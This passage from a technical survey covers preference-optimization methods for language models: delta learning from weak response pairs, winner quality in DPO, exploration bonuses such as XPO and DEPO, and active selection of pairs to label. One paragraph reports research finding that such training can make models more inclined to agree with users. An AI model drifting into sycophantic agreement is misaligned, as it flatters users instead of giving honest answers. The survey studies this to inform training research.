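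"Stage" is therefore a slightly misleading word. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the same policy can be in either stage depending on the corpus and the labeller. The test also doesn't measure variety, which they treat as essential early on. PairRM would probably have scored Llama-3's responses above those of the untrained Zephyr, so anyone following the test would have chosen Llama-3's, but they helped no more than Zephyr's own.

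A favourable test result also does not guarantee stable training. With SLiC-HF as the loss instead of DPO, the result favoured on-policy data for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, but the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that borrowed responses can be worse than the policy's own, contrary to the test's assumption. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses (the delta), even if imitating the better one would make the model worse.

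In the simplest experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The policy learned to increase or decrease the number of headings rather than match the number in the preferred responses.

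The same thing happened with general quality. They removed all UltraFeedback responses written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones raised it to 64.5.

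Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3, a model from Ai2. Ai2 had collected responses to 271,000 prompts from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy, but generated the responses with two small models from the same family and always labelled the larger model's response as the winner. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

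| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various stronger models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did about as well as the original data, without a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and using its labels instead gave a score of 62.9, so paying for a judge would not have improved the overall result here.

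### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts points by which side of a boundary they fall on. Each model can be represented as a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's answers to another's moves the student along

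better teacher's direction − worse teacher's direction

Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, which puts them at 54° and 72° from the correct direction. Their components along that direction are cos 54° = 0.59 and cos 72° = 0.31. The difference between the teachers therefore has a component of 0.28 along the correct direction, so it points partly the right way. This is true even if the student is 80% accurate, which is better than both teachers.

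The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which do the most harm if they point in the same direction as the student's own. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the errors seldom align. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve this student. Training still has to stop in time, because a student trained for too long ends up following the teachers' errors.

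The assumption that errors are random is weak. Two models from one family may differ consistently in style as well as quality, and the student will learn both differences.

The size of the quality difference between preferred and rejected responses also matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the average difference grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better preferred responses helped until they were about as good as Tülu's own, and had little effect beyond that.

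Training on two of the datasets made Tülu worse. In these, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion. Both responses became less likely during those runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that if both are far better than what the policy writes, lowering their probabilities may suppress good behaviour.

### The Olmo 3 recipe

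Ai2 adopted the idea for its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more supervised training on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the reasoning version worse. Ai2 instead used responses from Qwen3 32B as winners and responses from Qwen3 0.6B as losers for 200,000 prompts, with no judge labelling the pairs.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved on 11 of 17 measures after DPO. Its score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

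Qwen3 32B is much larger than the model in training, so this differs somewhat from the "weak beats weaker" recipe, but in both, responses no longer worth imitating can still be useful in a pair. The developers also had a practical reason to use just two models, since the usual approach needs a varied pool and few open models showed their reasoning. For the version without long reasoning, they had more models to choose from, and adding pairs labelled by an AI judge improved results further.

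The developers did not compare these pairs with on-policy preference data. After DPO, they used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, which raised its IFEval score to 88.2. They therefore trained on other models' responses before the model's own, the order that worked best for Zephyr.

### When the difference teaches the wrong thing

Later tests of weak pairs gave mixed results. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model's response was preferred to a 3-billion-parameter model's improved reasoning about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers. But in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), a similar pairing of two models trained to search for information lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

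It also checked the size-based labels against known answers. Most pairs couldn't be ranked this way, usually because both responses were wrong. Among the rest, the larger model's response was correct in 84% to 89% of pairs on agentic tasks, but only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point to a more systematic problem. If the same model always writes the winner, any habit of that model helps to predict the label. For a feature such as bullet points, guessing the winner from that feature alone succeeds with probability

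½ + ½ × |share of winners with the feature − share of losers with it|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bullet points which model wrote a response is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. Adding more models to the pool makes the cue less reliable, because a model that often uses bullet points then writes some of the winners and some of the losers.

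Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset and replaced its responses, using a single pair of models for each new dataset. The original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The original data also worked better for six other models.

An AI judge had labelled the original pairs, so this comparison changes both the labeller and the responses. However, using more models while still labelling by size recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. It remains unclear why Geng and colleagues succeeded with single pairs, including on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different generators and trained different models.

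A model can also learn unwanted behaviour along with the wanted kind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can become more inclined to agree with users after training on preference pairs unrelated to agreement, including pairs in which a response from Qwen3 32B is preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B.

### How good the winner has to be

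Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put much more weight on the winning response. Their analysis treats winners and losers as independent draws from two distributions, w and l. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β)

With β at 1, training doubles the weight of a response that is twice as common among winners as among losers. If the losers also come from the reference policy, π₀ and l cancel and the trained policy copies the winners. Pan and colleagues conclude that the winners' quality limits how good the policy can become. But with β at 0.1, training multiplies the same response's weight by 1,024. A small β can take the policy well past the average winner, which fits the experiment with bold headings.

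They tested the claim on the Tülu starting policy that Geng and colleagues used. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then built pairs from responses with different ranks.

| Winner | Loser | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
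| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Raising the quality of the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Better preferred responses also widen the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4.

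They also kept the best responses as winners and used fresh samples from the policy as losers. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for supervised training on the winners alone. The difference is small because lowering the probability of every response in proportion to how often the policy writes it leaves the policy unchanged on average. When β is small, almost the only remaining effect is to make the winners more likely. The policy learns much more from fresh samples if a labeller marks which of them are good.

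The disagreement with delta learning is partly about measurement. Winner quality made a large difference on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses, but a difference of only about a point on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged over tests that, like GSM8K, mostly have checkable answers. Measurement doesn't explain everything, because even on AlpacaEval, their winners from Qwen 2.5 3B, which itself scores 17.8, raised Tülu to 36.1, almost as high as the best winners in the table did. Winner quality matters, but a model can end up scoring well above the one that wrote its winners.

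### When borrowing makes sense

Of these studies, only the one by Sun and colleagues directly compares using only off-policy pairs with using only on-policy pairs. The delta learning experiments mostly show that, among data from other models, cheap data can match expensive data. Adding on-policy data can help even when the off-policy data are good. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the preferred responses in the off-policy data were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor.

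The most obvious reason to train on other models' responses is that the starting policy is weak, but whether a policy is weak depends on the task. On the general requests in UltraFeedback, Pythia-6.9B did worse with its own responses than with other models'. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a much smaller Pythia model did better with its own summaries than with other models', because it could already write some good ones. Competent policies can also benefit from other models' data. Tülu was already competent and still improved with responses from weaker models.

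Lack of variety explains more of the results. It fits Zephyr's small gains in the first round from both its own responses and Llama-3's, and Curci and colleagues' finding that more generators helped. It also fits Tang and colleagues' failure to train a good policy on pairs from a single finished policy. Sampling more responses from the policy being trained can also help. If only 1% of its responses are good, two samples per prompt, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, will seldom include a good one. The chance rises to 22% with 25 samples, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, and to 47% with 64, as in *CROCO*. Phi-2 might also have improved if PairRM had picked the best and worst of many samples, though a policy that almost never writes a good response would still need responses from another source.

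A better model seems neither necessary nor sufficient for off-policy data to help. Tülu learned from models no better than itself, while Zephyr gained no more from Llama-3's responses than from its own, and pairs from the largest Qwen models made Tülu worse. A better model is most useful when its responses differ from the policy's in ways that the preference labels reflect. At first, the responses in UltraFeedback differed from Zephyr's in many such ways. After one round of training, Zephyr could write better responses itself, and training on comparisons of those responses improved it four times as much as another pass through the corpus.

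## Exploration by rewarding unfamiliar responses

When neither the policy nor the models that generated a stored dataset are likely to produce a good response, a developer can add an *exploration bonus* to the training loss. This term moves the policy toward responses it has rarely written, before anyone knows whether they are better.

### How ordinary sampling can miss the better response

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly ordinary sampling can fail, using an example with one prompt and two possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of ½. The reference policy writes A with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 270,000 when β is 0.01. A policy that always writes A would score 0.875 on the RLHF objective after the KL penalty, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy.

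Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy, which starts as the reference policy, so nearly every pair compares B with itself. In such a pair, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is 0.69 for any policy and the gradient is zero. The policy doesn't change, so the next pair is just as unlikely to include A. The chance that T pairs in a row contain only B is at least (1 − 2ε)^T, which is about 37% when T is 1/(2ε).

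The general result holds for β below about 0.087 and rewards between 0 and 1. For every such β, there is a reference policy from which online DPO can, with constant probability, stay at least 1/8 below the best possible score for the first ½e^(1/(8β)) pairs. That is about 260 pairs when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01.

The same argument applies to iterative DPO, which collects a large batch in each round, and to offline DPO on pairs from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues say that PPO with a learned reward model can fail for the same reason. The bound doesn't apply to training on data from another model that writes A more often, or to methods with an exploration bonus. It is also a worst case, since the example leaves out anything a language model might learn about A from other prompts. Kim and colleagues prove that plain on-policy DPO converges quickly, but only if the first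 batch is large enough to make up for poor coverage.

### XPO step by step

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) changes both the sampling and the loss of online DPO:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and a fixed comparison policy, usually the reference policy, writes the other.
2. A labeller picks the better response, and the developer adds the pair to all the earlier ones.
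3. Training looks for the policy that minimizes

   DPO loss on all pairs + α × sum of log π(y′) over the comparison policy's responses y′

4. The new policy writes a response to the next prompt, and the process repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation data.

The number α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term falls when the policy gives less probability to the comparison policy's responses, whether those responses were preferred or rejected. The starting model already writes these responses often, so lowering their probability leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones.

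Penalizing a response that may have won follows a standard principle in reinforcement learning called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means acting as if the most favourable explanation of the data were true. If that explanation is true, the policy earns a high reward, and if not, the new labels help to correct it.

Suppose the reference policy writes A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time, β is 0.1, and every pair so far has compared B with itself. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so we can set B's reward to 0. The labels are then compatible with any reward for A.

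| Assumed reward of A | Probability of A under the best policy | DPO loss per pair | log π(B) | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.00007 | 0.69 | −0.00007 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | −0.92 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.69 | −5.41 | 0.54 |

The DPO loss is the same in every row, but XPO's extra term is lowest in the last row, where the assumption about A is most favourable. A policy trained this way would almost certainly write A next, and the labeller could then compare it with B. If A kept losing, the DPO loss would rise and training would lower A's probability again.

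Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show why the last two columns move together. If the comparison policy's responses have an average reward of zero, then

best possible score = −β × average of log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)) over the comparison policy's responses

In the third row, this gives −0.1 × (−0.92 + 0.01), or 0.09. So making familiar responses less likely is the same as assuming the best policy can achieve a higher score.

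### What XPO guarantees

XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability*, the smallest coverage coefficient that any single source of data could have for all the policies under consideration. In the lower-bound example, a source that produced A and B equally often would have a coefficient of at most 2, while the reference policy's is about 270,000 when β is 0.01. Running XPO doesn't require knowing what the ideal source is.

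After T pairs, the best policy found by XPO falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C_cov × log N / T)

Here C_cov is the coverability, N is the number of candidate policies, and rewards lie between 0 and R. V limits how far any candidate can move from the reference policy, since its log-ratios must stay between −V/β and V/β. The formula omits some logarithmic factors. It has no factor of e^(1/β), so it can be far better than what online DPO achieves in the example.

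The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the candidates include the best policy. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round, which is harder to achieve. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, so ordinary training can get stuck before reaching that minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get worse as β shrinks.

The table above suggests why. Raising A's assumed reward from 0 to 0.1 would raise the best possible score by less than 0.002, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 would add about 0.1. The bonus pushes A's reward up in proportion to A's current probability, so the push is weakest when A is rare. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that existing bonuses can fail to produce optimism under a KL penalty, and proposes a stricter condition that requires a bonus to favour responses that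 earlier policies rarely sampled.

### The cost of a large reward range

The factor e^(2R) in the shortfall is another weakness, because the number of pairs needed grows with its square, e^(4R). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to comparisons with weak responses.

Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 10, and the comparison policy always writes a response with a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first loses to it about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000, so a hundred labels would almost certainly show both winning every time. If a labeller compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time. Comparing against the reference policy therefore handicaps XPO once the current policy is much better.

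Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals and keeps the comparison policy fixed within each. The bonus depends on the current policy's estimated probability of beating the comparison policy, which can't exceed 1, rather than on the reward. The policy learned in one interval becomes the comparison policy for the next. Even a weak comparison policy provides enough information to improve the reward by a fixed amount, so about R intervals are enough to produce a comparison policy that is useful for judging the best responses.

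The number of pairs then grows as R^7 instead of exponentially. If R is 5, R^7 is about 78,000 and e^(4R) is about 490 million, though both bounds contain other factors. The main proof assumes that the chance that one response beats another is a linear function of known features, and that the best policy isn't too far from the reference policy in KL divergence.

An experiment with iterative DPO supports the point about comparison policies. One version sampled both responses from the latest policy, while the second sampled one of them from the starting model. After two rounds, both versions beat the starting model about 87% of the time. After three, the first version won 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. Xie and colleagues, however, warn that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small. The two concerns apply in different situations, since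 the model learns nothing from a comparison if the responses are identical or if the outcome is nearly certain.

### Value-incentivized preference optimization

Cen and colleagues' method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), fits a reward to the comparisons but favours rewards under which the best policy would score higher. Substituting the formula above turns this into a DPO loss with a bonus much like XPO's. Cen and colleagues regard XPO as a similar method with a different comparison policy.

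Reversing the sign of the bonus makes VPO suitable for offline training. VPO then favours reward functions with a lower best possible score, which keeps the policy close to the comparison policy. This is a practical form of pessimism. It also provides a theoretical reason for adding a term to DPO that keeps preferred responses from becoming less likely.

Cen and colleagues report improved results on summarization and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Their guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues point out that the online guarantee depends exponentially on the KL parameter β, so it doesn't establish an advantage over ordinary sampling when β is small.

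### A bonus based on past comparisons

XPO's bonus treats all comparison responses alike, even if the labeller has already judged hundreds of similar pairs. Reward ensembles address this by using disagreement between several reward models as a sign of uncertainty. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which instead measures how much a pair differs from earlier pairs.

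DEPO represents each response by 512 numbers, computed from the starting model's internal activations. The difference between two responses' numbers is the pair's feature vector ψ. The pair's uncertainty is

γ × √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs

I is the identity matrix, and γ and λ are positive numbers. Suppose γ and λ are both 1, and 99 past pairs each have the same feature vector, of length 1. A new pair with that feature vector has an uncertainty of 1/√100, or 0.1, while a pair whose vector has the same length but a perpendicular direction has an uncertainty of 1. The theoretical version of DEPO uses this uncertainty to raise the estimated chance that the policy's response will win, which rewards the policy for writing responses that produce unfamiliar comparisons.

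The practical version instead computes the bonus on stored pairs, to avoid generating more responses. The uncertainty of these pairs no longer depends on what the policy writes, so it can only change how strongly training adjusts the stored response. In the published formula, the bonus also makes the comparison response more likely, whereas XPO's makes it less likely. Unless this is a misprint, the experiments don't really test the mechanism described in the theory.

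The theoretical advantage is doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues say that diverse comparisons reduce the main loss due to exploration from the order of d√T to √(dT/v), where d is the number of features and v measures how evenly the comparisons cover them. But they also assume that feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so v can't exceed 1/d and the second expression is never smaller than the first. Their bound also grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards, even with diverse comparisons.

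### How much the bonuses have gained

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with online DPO, XPO and Chen and colleagues' method, which they call POPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using another model to label the preference data. In a separate programming experiment, they started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and preferred whichever program passed more tests. The last three columns show the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved on the first attempt.

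| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Win rate over starting model | Easy problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | – | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Online DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from online DPO, which gained 26 points without a bonus. DEPO added another five. When the training labeller judged the responses, DEPO's lead over online DPO was only 1.6 points. Its lead on easy and medium programming problems was about four points. The programming results have no error bars, and the starting model oddly solved more hard problems than medium ones.

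The gains also depend on tuning. Doubling DEPO's chosen bonus strength lowered its win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as online DPO's. DEPO's comparisons were spread more evenly across the feature space than those from the other methods, which is some evidence that the bonus changed which pairs the policy produced.

The AlpacaEval scores for the three earlier methods are within 0.04 points of those Chen and colleagues published. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the two sets of results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

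Xie and colleagues' own experiment provides separate evidence for XPO. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval and online DPO scored 27.3%, a lead similar to the one in the table. However, Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such win rates by three or four points. The two methods also scored about nine points lower than in the table, although both experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the choice of labeller and prompts may have mattered more than the bonus.

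This experiment didn't follow the theoretical algorithm closely either. It sampled both responses from the current policy and used only three large batches. The bonus was halved in the second round and removed in the third.

Exploration bonuses may also have the side effect of making responses longer. Chen and colleagues found that XPO and SE-POPO produced responses about 4% longer than online DPO's, and they suggest that penalizing the likelihood of comparison responses encourages longer writing.

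### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues prove that the plain reward estimate, which they showed is enough for offline training, can also make online training efficient without a bonus. Their method, *greedy sampling*, samples one response from the best policy for the current estimate and the other from the reference policy, as in XPO.

They measure *regret*, the sum of the policy's shortfalls over all T rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of the order of

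e^(1/β) × d × log T

where d measures how complicated the possible rewards are. Earlier bounds for methods with bonuses often grew as √T. If T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √T grows tenfold while log T grows by only half.

This result and Xie and colleagues' claim that deliberate exploration is necessary can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues study how regret grows with more comparisons when β is fixed, while Xie and colleagues study what happens as β gets smaller. The table compares the two bounds.

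| β, with rewards from 0 to 1 | Pairs after which online DPO may still fail | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bound doesn't apply | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | Bound doesn't apply | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10^43 |

The greedy bound allows far more regret than the failure in Xie and colleagues' example would cause. When β is small, the bound is too large to show that greedy sampling works in practice. The theories would conflict only if greedy sampling could avoid the exponential dependence on 1/β in that example, which Wu and colleagues don't claim. Xie and colleagues expect that tighter bounds are possible when β is large.

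The KL penalty also affects whether a rare response is worth finding. Suppose the reference policy writes a response once in 1,000 samples, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative. With β at 1, the best policy still writes it only 0.3% of the time, so missing it barely lowers the reward. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes it 96% of the time, so missing it lowers the reward substantially. The effect depends on β relative to the range of rewards, so a β of 0.1 with rewards spanning 5 points is like a β of 0.02 in the table.

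Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in a simulation with six possible responses and β at 1. Its regret was only slightly higher than that of methods with a bonus. But rare responses matter little at that setting, so the simulation doesn't show how well greedy sampling works when β is small. The language-model experiments used a β of 0.1 for XPO and 0.03 for DEPO, where exploration could matter more. The small gains in those experiments may mean that the starting models already wrote good responses often enough, or that the practical bonuses did little to make them try new ones.

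## Choosing the most informative pair to label, and how many labels it saves

Exploration bonuses change which responses the policy generates. With *active selection*, the developer instead generates extra responses and sends only the most useful pair to the labeller. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs. Many of these pairs would add almost nothing to a reward model's training, because the two responses have the same content or the winner is obvious.

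### Toss-ups and unknowns

A reward model can give two responses equal chances of winning for two reasons. It may have learned from many labels that people are evenly split between such responses, or it may have learned nothing about them. A single reward model outputs 0.5 either way. An *ensemble*, which is a group of reward models with different random starting weights, can separate the two cases. Suppose three models predict the chance that the first response in a pair wins:

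| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known toss-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unknown outcome | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| Known winner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for the unknown pair is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3.

We can see what a label is worth by treating the three models as equally plausible, then reweighting each one by the probability it gave to the observed result. If the first response wins the unknown pair, the weights become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.71. A label on the toss-up changes neither the weights nor the prediction, because all three models gave the result the same probability, so only the unknown pair is worth labeling.

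The models can agree and still be wrong. If all three make the same error, the variance is zero and the developer never asks for the label that would correct it.

Many selection rules use a single model, so they can't make this distinction. *CoAct* (2026) describes two rules from Muldrew and colleagues (2024). One picks the prompts for which the policy's output has the highest entropy, and the other picks the pairs whose order the policy is least certain about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also treats near-ties as the most informative pairs. This makes sense when labels are scarce, since comparisons with a clear winner add little information. But a rule based only on near-ties would keep selecting a pair even after hundreds of labels had shown that the two responses are preferred about equally often.

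According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), ensemble disagreement is the most common selection rule based on uncertainty. The version described in the paper measures how much the models disagree about which response wins, ignoring how far apart their predicted probabilities are. Two models that give the same response a 0.49 and a 0.51 probability of winning therefore count as disagreeing, although both predictions are close to even. Using the variance of the predicted probabilities instead avoids this problem.

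### A first test with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested active selection while training only the reward model. For each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them for labelling. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human labellers. Its labels were noisy because it sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and two labels for the same pair would have matched only about 62% of the time.

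The ensemble consisted of ten small networks, or *heads*. Each computed a reward from Gemini Nano's internal representation of a response. The researchers updated the heads after every 32 labels but never changed Gemini Nano. To measure progress, they had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, they compared the response that the reward model scored highest with an ordinary response.

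They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- **Passive:** two random responses.
- **Boltzmann:** responses with high predicted rewards are more likely to be chosen, using a single reward model.
- **Infomax:** the pair whose predicted outcome has the highest variance across the heads.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** the favourite response of one randomly chosen head and the favourite of another.

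Double Thompson sampling worked best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the performance that passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it spends labels on differences that don't matter. An invented example with two heads and four responses shows how:

| Response | Reward from head 1 | Reward from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
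| A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| D | −4.0 | −1.0 |

The two heads put C's chance of beating D at 0.95 and 0.05, a variance of 0.205, and A's chance of beating B at 0.62 and 0.38, a variance of 0.015. Infomax therefore selects C and D for labeling, even though both heads score A and B far above them. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, the two candidates for best response.

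The experiment showed that choosing which pairs to label can save labels. But it only picked the best of 100 responses, so it left out the hardest part of training, which is making rare responses more common.

### Updating the policy and choosing pairs together

In March 2026, many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method to a policy that changes during training (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*). They started with a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 training prompts, covering subjects such as writing, programming, mathematics and summarization, with one label per prompt. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

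They compared four training procedures:

| Procedure | Responses labelled | When the policy changes | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting policy | After all the labels are in | At random |
| Periodic | From the latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start | At random |
| Online | From the current policy | Every 64 labels | At random from 16 responses |
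| Information-directed | From the current policy | Every 64 labels | Highest variance among 16 responses |

In the information-directed procedure, one round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 heads predict the outcome of all 120 possible pairs, and the pair with the highest variance goes to the labeller.
3. The 64 labels update the main reward model and then the heads.
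4. The reward model scores the responses, and these scores update the policy.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. The reward model scores these too, and they contribute to the same policy update without any new labels.

Each head combines a small network with fixed random weights and another that learns from the labels. The trained networks learn to cancel out the random ones where labels are plentiful, so the heads agree there, but the random differences remain elsewhere. All 100 heads share the main reward model's internal representation of a response, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters but can't disagree about anything the representation leaves out.

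One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a label would help settle which answer people want.

The policy learns from the reward model's predictions instead of directly from the labels. If the reward model gives response A a 0.8 chance of beating B, A gets a training signal of 0.8 − 0.5, or +0.3, and B gets −0.3. Training raises or lowers each response's probability accordingly, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. Only a quarter of the comparisons in each policy update involve a labelled pair. Most of the others are between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.

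Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the version with a reward model. The result fits the explanation that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

### The collapse of online runs

Earlier online methods often improved the policy for a while and then made it sharply worse. A developer can keep a version of the policy from before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive number ε to every training signal, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, gave better policies than either remedy.

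With an invented ε of 0.02, the signals in the example above become +0.32 and −0.28. They add up to 0.04, rather than the zero they always add up to without the nudge, so each update slightly favours the two sampled responses over everything else the policy might write. If the reward model gives the responses equal scores, both become slightly more likely instead of staying the same.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. One possibility is that repeatedly lowering the probability of losing responses moves probability to responses nobody has sampled or scored, as can happen with DPO. A small upward push on every sampled response would counteract this.

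Similar findings in other kinds of reinforcement learning make this more plausible. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) studies the constant that developers subtract from each reward before updating the policy. When the responses come from a policy other than the one being trained, this constant controls the balance between positive and negative examples, and choosing it well is essential for good results. Adding ε is equivalent to subtracting a constant slightly below 0.5.

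*ASymPO* (2026) reports a collapse in asynchronous training, where an older copy of the policy writes responses while the current one is being updated. With the simplest loss, the reward rose early in training and later fell almost to zero on all three models tested. Since the reward itself fell, this wasn't over-optimization. The collapse in preference training may have a similar cause, but a falling win rate alone isn't enough to rule out over-optimization.

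### How much comes from selection?

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy matched an offline policy trained on 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from both updating online and choosing which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for offline training and three other procedures, all of which improved on it, but they give a label ratio only for the complete method.

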